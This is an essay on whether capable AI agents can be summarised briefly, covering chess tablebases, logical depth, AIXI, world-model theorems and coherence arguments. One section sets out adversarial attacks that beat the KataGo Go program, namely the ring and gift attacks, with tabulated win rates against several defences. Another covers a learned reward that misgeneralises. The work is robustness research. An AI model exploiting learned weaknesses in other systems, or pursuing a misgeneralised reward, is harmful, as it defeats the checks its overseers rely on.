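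Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose an ending they expected to be even harder, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfect 71-move win and asked them to divide it into phases. As a guide, they enclosed Roycroft's attempt to divide a two-bishop win into five phases. Only three grandmasters replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the poor response to awe at the complexity of the problem. This is partly a guess, since the others may have had many reasons for not replying, but the three who replied don't seem to have been confident in their answers.

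Even a partial understanding can be useful. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to an ending with two bishops against a knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won when play resumed. Beating a human grandmaster required much less understanding than predicting every move in the table would have.

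### Logical depth

Description length can't explain why these moves are so hard to read, because a short program generates them all. The trouble is that the program takes a long time to run. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this, *logical depth*, which is roughly the computing time that a short description needs to produce its output. To define it exactly, we choose a tolerance of s bits. The depth of a string x is then

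the shortest running time of any program that prints x and that nobody could shorten by s bits or more.

Without the condition on length, every string would be shallow, because a program that contains the whole string can print it quickly. The condition rules out that program if a much shorter one can produce the same string.

A million zeros are shallow, since a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are almost certainly shallow too. They have no description much shorter than themselves, so a program that lists them all is close to the shortest possible, and it runs fast. Bennett's example of something deep is an almanac that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating.

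Tablebases appear to be deep in the same way. Nobody has proved this for the ordinary board, where a short and fast program for perfect play might still exist. But Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no fast program can play perfectly on boards of every size.

Someone who wants to know a perfect player's next move can therefore use either the program that generates the tables or the finished tables. The program is short but slow, and the Lichess project needed five months to complete the seven-piece tables. The tables give the move at once but take up 18.4 terabytes. A summary that people can read has to be both short and fast to use, and in endings like these the only known way to get both is to accept some errors, as the rules of thumb in chess textbooks do.

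People who won't accept errors may have to wait a long time for an answer. One of the most famous chess endings comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to show convincingly that only one move, a bishop move, would have drawn. Anyone can now look up the answer in the eight-piece tables.

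### Predicting an agent without running it

A simple argument supports Kosoy's view that predicting an agent accurately amounts to running it. If you had a method for predicting exactly which move a board-game champion would make in any position, you could play those moves yourself and do as well as the champion. Your method would therefore have to include whatever computation it takes to choose moves that good.

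This shows that the predictor must be as capable as the agent, but not that it must go through the same steps. If a chess program counts to a billion before each move, a predictor can leave out the counting. A tablebase can often predict the moves of a program that searches through millions of positions, because many positions have only one winning move. But there isn't always a shortcut. Under the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science, for any reasonable time limit there are tasks that some program can finish within the limit and no program can finish much faster. If an agent's choices depend on such a task, nobody can predict them exactly without doing nearly as much work as the agent. We can't tell from the theorem which real agents are like this.

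Predicting only the outcome doesn't avoid the problem, because doing so exactly, in every position, is nearly as hard as playing perfectly. If you could tell for every chess position whether White can force a win, you could play White almost perfectly by checking each legal move and choosing one that led to a won position. You might not make progress, but you would never throw a win away.

Summarising the behaviour gets much easier if we can tolerate mistakes. With a rook and bishop against two knights, White wins about 95% of positions. Recording the outcomes one by one takes one bit per position, but the rule "White wins" reduces this to about 0.29 bits, including the bits needed to mark the exceptions. With a rook and knight against two knights, White wins only 70% of positions with White to move, and the same rule only reduces the record to 0.88 bits per position. The rule is also useless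 for the 262-move win, where shifting a king by one square can turn the win into a draw.

Coarse prediction works best when one side has a large advantage, so that many different moves lead to the same result. Yudkowsky pointed out that a weak player against a champion can't predict the champion's moves, but can confidently predict who will win. In a 2008 chapter, he gave the example of riding through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict any of the friend's turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. If a road is closed, the friend will take another route and they will still arrive.

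Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, use the airport example to suggest that very competent systems may have simple goals even when their means are complex. They still expect human goals to be too complicated to write down by hand. But they expect this complexity to stay constant or grow slowly while agents' methods quickly become more complex, so examining the goal directly should become increasingly worthwhile. They offer this as a reason for their research and didn't test it.

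Michaud and colleagues trained a neural network to predict rewards in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The obvious rule is "output 1 if the agent is on the block", but the network had learned something closer to "output 1 if no block is visible". The two rules agree during training because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When the researchers removed the block, the network's output was close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached anything. They note that if the world contained an object that destroyed goal blocks, this reward would encourage an agent to head for that object. Both rules are short, but anyone who assumed the obvious one would badly mispredict what such an agent would do.

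### When "it wins" is wrong

Predicting that a strong agent will reach its goal also depends on the agent being good enough. A tablebase program certainly is, because backward induction amounts to a proof that it wins from every won position. We can judge other programs only by their past results.

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human player. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program that beat it in more than 97% of games. The attacking program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only to exploit it. It is otherwise a weak player and loses to human amateurs.

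The attacker lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to beat them consistently without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained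 new attackers against each defence. The table shows how often the attackers won and how many positions the defending program examined before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made examples (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
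| Hand-made examples (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Freshly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same fresh attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

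The defences did make attacks harder. The version trained with hand-made examples never lost to the original attacker, and the version with nine rounds of training nearly defeated the fresh attack when it was given longer to think. But a program that can beat a fixed attack may still lose to a new one, and new attacks took fairly little computing power to train. The fresh attack that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into training its victim.

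*ResTNet* (2024) tested a network that combines the older design with a transformer and greatly reduced the ring attack's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues point out that the network was still vulnerable to some of the known ring positions, which came from the original attack. Training a new attacker against the network would be a better test.

"KataGo wins" is an accurate summary of almost all its ordinary games, but most of the exceptions involve a kind of position that an opponent can create on purpose. In Dennett's example of Ella, the case that mattered most was rare, whereas an adversary can make this kind of position come up in most games.

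We can improve the summary by adding "except when it has a ring to defend". That clause covers most of the failures, because nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. It doesn't cover the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. Nobody knew to add the clause until someone had trained a program to look for weaknesses.

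### Do capable minds share our concepts?

Human amateurs easily learn to spot a ring of stones in danger of capture, but KataGo didn't learn this reliably even after training on many examples. Words like "angry" are short only because people share the concept, so they may be poor descriptions of what a capable agent does if its concepts are very different from ours.

Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that machines would find useful concepts in large tables and teach them to people. In their demonstration, a program called CIGOL received two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. It proposed a rule that was too broad, which the user rejected. CIGOL then created a new relation between the rows of the two kings, labelled it "p39", and prompted the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent".

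People already had that concept. In a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for concepts that people might not have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They compared lines of play AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in its neural network's activity that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from example positions and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

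Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored better on the new positions than they had at the start. This suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero discovered for itself. But four is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers had also chosen the concepts for being teachable, so the result is little evidence about the ones they discarded. And the grandmasters learned from examples rather than from a stated rule, so they may have become better at choosing AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain them.

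The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a general reason to expect different minds to share concepts. The exact positions of the molecules in a box of gas soon stop mattering to anything far away. Almost everything a distant observer can use is captured by a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks that most of the physical world is like this, and that many kinds of mind will therefore learn roughly the same summaries, including the concepts people use every day.

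If he is right, people and AI systems should be able to describe the world to each other quite briefly, but people still might not be able to describe an AI system's behaviour briefly. Everyone who studies the 262-move win agrees on what a rook, a knight and a check are, but this doesn't help them see why White plays any particular move.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related proposal about neural networks in 2024, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They think that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, they took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap tended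 to be larger for more capable language models, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly share some structure, but most of the items on the two lists still differ.

Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the lists of numbers that different language models use to represent the meaning of a text. The system never saw the same text in both forms. Such translation would be very hard if the models didn't arrange meanings in similar ways, so the result is good evidence of convergence among models trained on text.

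Two papers from 2026 found less convergence. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that some measures of similarity rise just because the networks are larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still agreed to some extent about which items are close neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison between pictures and captions with millions of examples instead of a thousand, and the agreement fell substantially. In a small collection, a picture of a dog may have only a few other dogs to match, so a model can do well by recognising dogs. In a collection of millions, it has to pick out the most similar dogs from thousands, and the vision and language models often disagreed about which those were.

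So the evidence that people and models share broad categories is stronger than the evidence that they share fine distinctions. Most of it comes from models trained on human writing and photographs, which could have picked up human concepts from that data. KataGo and AlphaZero are better evidence of what a system learns without human examples. AlphaZero had concepts that grandmasters could learn but didn't already have, and KataGo lacked one that amateurs find easy.

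## Must a more capable agent be more complex?

An agent can master one game without being complex. The program that generates chess tablebases, for example, is short yet leads to perfect play. But the rules of chess are also short, and an agent that copes with many different worlds might need a much longer program. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018; first appeared in 2006) proves a version of this for agents that only have to predict.

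Legg's predictors are programs that read the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. They can use unlimited time and memory. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first.

A simple predictor can learn some very complicated sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a million coin tosses and then continues with zeros for ever. Legg asked whether a simple predictor could learn *every* sequence up to some high level of complexity. It can't, and the proof is short:

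1. Take any predictor, ask for its first guess, and write down the opposite digit.
2. Show the predictor that digit, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite. Carry on for ever.
3. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
4. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each answer. This takes only a few more lines than the predictor itself, say c bits.
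5. Now suppose the predictor learns every sequence with a description of up to n bits. It doesn't learn the contrary sequence, so that sequence must need more than n bits. The predictor must therefore need more than n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence up to a million bits of complexity must be about a million bits long. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a program built to contradict the predictor can estimate the odds of each guess and write down the less likely digit. Legg also shows that a predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough to learn every sequence up to n bits of complexity, so the bound is nearly exact. The result extends to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

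Legg's second theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms has a complexity threshold. For any level of complexity above it, nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular program learns to predict every sequence up to that level. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

To see why, suppose a proof existed for some very large n. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor the proof was about. The program's length would be a fixed number of bits plus roughly the logarithm of n, and that logarithm is only about 20 bits when n is a million. But the program would then be a short description of a predictor that, by the first theorem, has no short description. Legg concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

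These theorems don't show that capable agents in our world need long programs, because they depend on sequences that nobody could compute in practice. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and predicts using the first one whose output matches those digits. With 50 digits, this takes about 5 × 10^30 steps. A short program can therefore learn any pattern that a computer could produce in a reasonable time, but this one is far too slow to be of use. Agents that have to be quick might still need long programs.

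Legg's bound does not apply to Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every possible program, weights each by the simplicity prior, discards those that contradict the digits so far, and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest. It can be defined in a few lines, and on any computable sequence it makes at most roughly as many mistakes as the sequence's complexity in bits. But no computer can carry it out, so no program can generate a sequence by running it and reversing each prediction. Such a sequence exists, but it isn't computable, and the method is only meant to learn computable ones.

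### AIXI and the choice of language

In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's method into an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and weights each by the simplicity prior. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

The sum runs over all environments ν, K(ν) is the description length of ν, and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in ν, with later rewards counting for less. Legg and Hutter later proposed this sum as a measure of intelligence, which makes AIXI the most intelligent possible agent by definition.

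AIXI is a very short theory of a capable agent, but it says little about how the agent will behave until a programming language is chosen. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing this language can change everything the agent does, whereas in compression and Solomonoff prediction it adds only a constant number of bits or mistakes.

For any policy that a computer can run, such as "do nothing", we can define an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. In a programming language chosen for this purpose, this environment has such a short program that it gets half of the total weight, while the usual mixture gets only ε/2, where ε is a small number. Both make the same predictions as long as the agent follows the policy,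 so nothing the agent observes in that time can weaken its belief that deviating would lose it all future reward.

If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that it will be punished for disobeying. Disobeying earns a reward only if the threat is false, so its expected reward is at most 0.0099, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1. AIXI will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 for doing nothing.

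Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets one digit in three right, AIXI would stick to that policy, even though guessing by coin toss would get one in two right. For any policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it if its lifetime is finite.

With ε at 0.01, translating an ordinary program into the rigged language adds fewer than ten bits. Translating in the other direction adds more bits, because the translator has to include the protected policy. Leike and Hutter think we should regard such languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Even if we required short translations to and from some standard language, we would still have to choose the standard.

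AIXI gets stuck because it never tests the threat, so the usual remedy is to make it explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that one were real. Exploring can be dangerous, since some threats are real. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring version of AIXI has to take actions that it expects to turn out extremely badly.

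Two agents can both follow the AIXI formula, live in the same world and prefer simple hypotheses, yet behave completely differently for ever. An observer who knows that an agent is AIXI still has to find out its prior before predicting what it will do. Bennett argues that simplicity isn't what makes a rule work in new cases. In his experiments, choosing the rule that excluded the fewest possibilities, instead of the shortest rule, improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%.

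### Does a good controller need a model of its world?

People have also argued that a capable agent must be complicated because its world is. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), stated a simple version called the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose that a disturbance can take 64 forms, that a regulator has 8 possible responses, and that each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 8. To guarantee a single outcome, it needs 64 responses.

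But an agent can have many possible responses and still have a short description. For example, a one-line program can cancel any number by adding its negative, so it has an unlimited number of responses.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) defines the best regulator as the one that makes the outcome most predictable, as measured by the outcome's entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to report it. The paper's theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. If it sometimes chose a response that led to one outcome and sometimes a response that led to another, it could make the outcome more predictable by favouring one of them. If two responses lead to the same outcome, using both adds needless complexity.

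Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title suggests, because any fixed rule from states to responses counts as a "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the rule may give the same response to every state. If leaving a switch off always keeps a room dark, a regulator that leaves it off is a "model" of the weather outside. Conant and Ashby also admit that some equally good regulators aren't models even in this sense, though these are needlessly complicated. Thobani concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models. People still take the theorem at face value, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) does.

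Others have tried to repair the good regulator theorem. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But Virgo and colleagues add that a model simpler than the true environment may make more sense of the agent, so their theorem doesn't set a minimum complexity. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds a limit on memory. Suppose a regulator sees some evidence now, learns only later what it will need the evidence for, and can't store all of it. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the best it can do is store a summary of what the evidence implies about the system, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

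Richens and colleagues have the strongest result. They assume a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its allowed failure rate.

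They show how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some probability P, which we don't know. We ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and make one of two things happen: either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent has to show by its first action which one it is aiming for. If P is 0.3, a competent agent will choose "more than" when r is 10 and "at most" when r is 60. By trying different values of r, we find that it switches at around 30, and this tells us that P is about 0.3. In general, the error is at most

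√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, goals of 101 steps determine P to within about 0.07, and goals of 10,001 steps to within 0.007. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, goals of 101 steps allow an error of 0.005, five times the true value. So an agent can be very capable by this standard and contain almost no information about the rare transitions in its world.

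Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of their world.

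The same short procedure extracts a model from any agent the theorem covers, so the agent's policy can't have a much shorter description than the simplest model of that accuracy. Conversely, an accurate model plus a general planning program is enough to pursue any of these goals. If we ignore computing time, the simplest general agent is therefore about as complex as its world, at the level of detail that its goals require. By this measure, an agent that only plays chess can be simple, but one that has to sail round Africa needs to know a good deal about its coastline, which was Kosoy's example of something with no short description.

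### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, thought a simple agent could produce complicated behaviour. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep ridge at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path, drawn on paper, is irregular and hard to describe. But the ant has only a rough sense of where home is, and it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon attributes the complexity of the path to the beach. He suggests that a small robot with a few rules, such as "if you can't climb it, go round it", might behave similarly.

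The path takes a long description on its own, but only a short one if the reader already has a map of the beach. This is encouraging for people who want to summarise behaviour, because they can often study the beach separately.

Simon then makes the same claim about people, but counts a person's memory as part of the environment. This is a large concession, because most of what distinguishes a doctor's work from a plumber's is in their memories. Anyone who wants to predict what the doctor will prescribe needs to know what is there, whether or not we count it as part of the environment. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) objected more broadly, citing the ant as an example of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as complete. But Simon acknowledges that an ant's cells are very complicated. He claims only that these details may not matter much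 to how it gets home, and that we can test this.

Simon's test is whether a few simple properties account for the ant's behaviour in this environment and similar ones. Rules worked out on one beach should also predict the path on another. We could also remove a pebble without the agent noticing. An agent that reacts to what it touches will walk straight across the gap, whereas one that relies on a stored map will walk round where the pebble was. Or we could give the agent a new destination behind a long barrier. Simon says the ant is easily lured into long detours because it doesn't look ahead, but an agent with a good map would avoid them.

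Simon's ant is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that can pursue many goals over many steps. They also proved that *myopic* agents, which care only about the result of their next action, don't need a world model. The ant is close to myopic, since it has one goal and responds only to the obstacle in front of it. We should therefore expect agents to become less like the ant as they become more general, and to model more of their environment internally.

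Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, proposes a way to measure how much of the world an agent contains. We take the description length of the world W, add that of the agent R, and subtract the length of the shortest description of both together:

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

An agent that carries a detailed map shares many bits with its world, while Simon's ant shares few. Ruffini compares the world's output when the agent is switched on and when it is switched off. Suppose the agent shares M bits with the world and makes the output simpler by Δ bits. Under a simplicity prior, the probability of any particular pair of world and agent is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), so pairs that share far fewer than Δ bits are very unlikely.

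Unlikely pairs can still exist. If an agent silences a noisy machine by holding down its off switch, the output becomes far simpler, but the agent's program is tiny, so it can't share more than a few bits of information with anything. No program can compute description lengths exactly, so we would have to estimate M with ordinary compression software, which could easily miss what the agent and its world have in common.

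### Many tricks or one way of learning

Even if general agents have to contain a lot of information about the world, they might all acquire it by the same simple method. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky didn't think so. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he asks what trick makes us intelligent and answers: "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought the power of intelligence comes from many different methods, with no single principle behind them. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky wasn't looking for a universal method of inference or a unifying mathematical theory.

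The participant who raised matrix multiplication under Ngo's essay argued for a similar view. Problems contain regularities that help us solve them. Many problems share some of these, such as the rules of probability, but others are peculiar to one kind of problem. An agent may have to use several at once to solve a problem in a reasonable time, and no algorithm can quickly exploit every regularity in every problem. We can combine many special methods into one program, but it will be long and hard to compress. The participant suggested that human intelligence could be a "laundry list" of such methods.

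The argument for a laundry list applies only to fast agents. Legg's brute-force predictor has a short program and exploits every regularity that a computer could produce in a reasonable time, but it needs 10^30 steps to deal with 50 digits. The argument also leaves open how the list gets written, and an agent could learn most of it.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that, over 70 years of AI research, researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to make programs use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. Speech recognition and computer vision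 followed the same pattern.

Sutton agrees with Minsky about the contents of minds, which he calls "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks they are complex because the outside world is. In his view, researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods that can discover such things, mainly search and learning. In terms of the four claims at the start, Sutton expects a capable agent to begin with a short program, but doesn't expect what it becomes to have a short description.

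Sutton's examples are good evidence that general methods tend to win, though he chose them himself rather than sampling at random. They are weaker evidence that these methods need nothing else built in. He acknowledges that vision networks still had some built-in structure, such as *convolution*, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. Michael Nielsen objects that Sutton doesn't say how long "ultimately" is. General methods might win in five years or a hundred, and until then a hybrid of learning and human knowledge might do better.

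In the discussion under Ngo's essay, someone defended simplicity much as Sutton does, noting that simple "meta-algorithms" can discover the complicated solutions. The reply was that researchers train neural networks by a simple procedure, *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors, but they can't work out from the procedure how the trained network behaves. A person with the learning program and all the training data could reproduce the agent exactly, but only by repeating the whole training. Like the program behind the chess tablebases, the learning program is short but takes a long time to run.

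## Can every capable agent be described as pursuing a simple goal?

Someone who can't repeat an agent's whole training might still predict what it will do by working out its goal. According to a well-known argument, this should be possible for any sufficiently capable agent, because such an agent has to act as if it had one consistent goal.

The argument relies on expected utility. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3. Decision theorists extend this to things other than money by giving each outcome a number, its *utility*, that measures how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. An agent is *coherent* if it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of one fixed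 utility function.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument, which draws on work by Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to cost it something it values.
2. Very capable agents won't accept such trades.
3. So very capable agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

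### Pumping money out of an agent

Suppose an agent has an apple and 10 pence. It prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again, but only 7 pence. After two more rounds it has an apple and one penny. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

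The agent loses money because its preferences go round in a circle. Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions will behave as if it maximises expected utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
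- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is too likely.

The argument therefore needs a money pump against violations of each condition. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds compelling ones for the first three conditions but not for continuity. Bales describes the closest thing to a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. The agent isn't certain to lose, because it gets a little extra safety for its penny, though paying may look foolish. A capable AI system might behave like this by design, for example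 if its makers taught it to treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

The money-pump argument for completeness is also disputed. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that money-pump arguments aren't theorems, since they depend on assumptions about agents that may be false. Suppose an agent can't rank a banana against an apple, and adding a penny to the apple doesn't help it decide. It might swap an apple and a penny for the banana, then swap the banana for an apple alone, losing the penny. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Critics reply that an agent following this rule has in effect changed its preferences. Bales suspects that the argument does succeed if we only want to predict behaviour.

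### How strong is the pressure?

Even where a money pump exists, a capable agent may not protect itself against it. Bales gives the example of a company whose three directors decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies let their boards vote this way despite fierce competition, so either these circular preferences do little harm or voting has benefits that make up for the harm.

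An agent with circular preferences loses something only if events or other agents lead it through the cycle. Another agent can do this deliberately only if it knows about the preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent against threats, fraud or a trader who knows the market better. Making a system coherent takes effort that could go into teaching it about finance instead, and computing expected utilities exactly is intractable if the agent describes the world in much detail.

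Bales points out another problem that can arise when an AI system trains its own successor. If the first system's preferences are circular (it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of them. The successor might pay for a swap that the first system thinks makes things worse. Bales concludes only that development will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

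Katja Grace came to a similar view in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She argues that the threat of loss changes an agent only if the agent can notice the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make it a priority, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. She thinks agents are pushed towards coherence, but "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

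Grace thinks pressure to become more consistent would usually make agents more goal-directed too, though this is a weaker claim than the original argument. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably come to value a red ball at about twelve blue ones. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride dolphins, although that would be just as coherent. It will also waste less. A company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different aims will spend much of its effort undoing its own work, so it would get further in some direction if it kept any one of them. This seems plausible for agents that start with fairly ordinary goals, but Grace offers it as a hypothesis and has not measured how strong the effect is.

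### A utility function for any behaviour

There is a more basic problem with the argument. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that every agent maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

We can construct a utility function that gives an agent a score of 1 at every step, whatever it does, and gives no other behaviour a higher score. This works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility, though it would be odd to say that either has a goal.

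Even the owner of the apple can be described this way. Bales notes that we can say the agent wanted a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. On this reading, nobody exploited the agent, because it paid 3 pence and got what it wanted at each step.

We can rule out this reading by assuming that utility depends only on which fruit the agent holds and how much money it has. The trades then imply that it prefers a banana and 9p to an apple and 10p, a carrot and 8p to a banana and 9p, and an apple and 7p to a carrot and 8p. So it must prefer an apple and 7p to an apple and 10p, which is impossible if it values money. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about what the agent cares about, and that assumption doesn't follow from coherence. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system will care only about snapshots of the world. People don't, since they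 care about things like whether somebody kept a promise.

Shah's utility function U is a poor summary of the policy because the shortest programs for the two differ in length by at most a small constant. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for U, by running the policy and outputting 1 if the action being scored matches the policy's. A few extra lines also turn a program for U back into the policy, by trying each action and taking the one that scores 1.

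If the earlier agent that checks twenty facts makes choices that follow no pattern, its policy takes about a million bits to write down, and so does its utility function. Describing the agent as maximising that function is therefore no shorter than describing its policy directly. The twitching robot's utility function is short, but no shorter than the description "it twitches".

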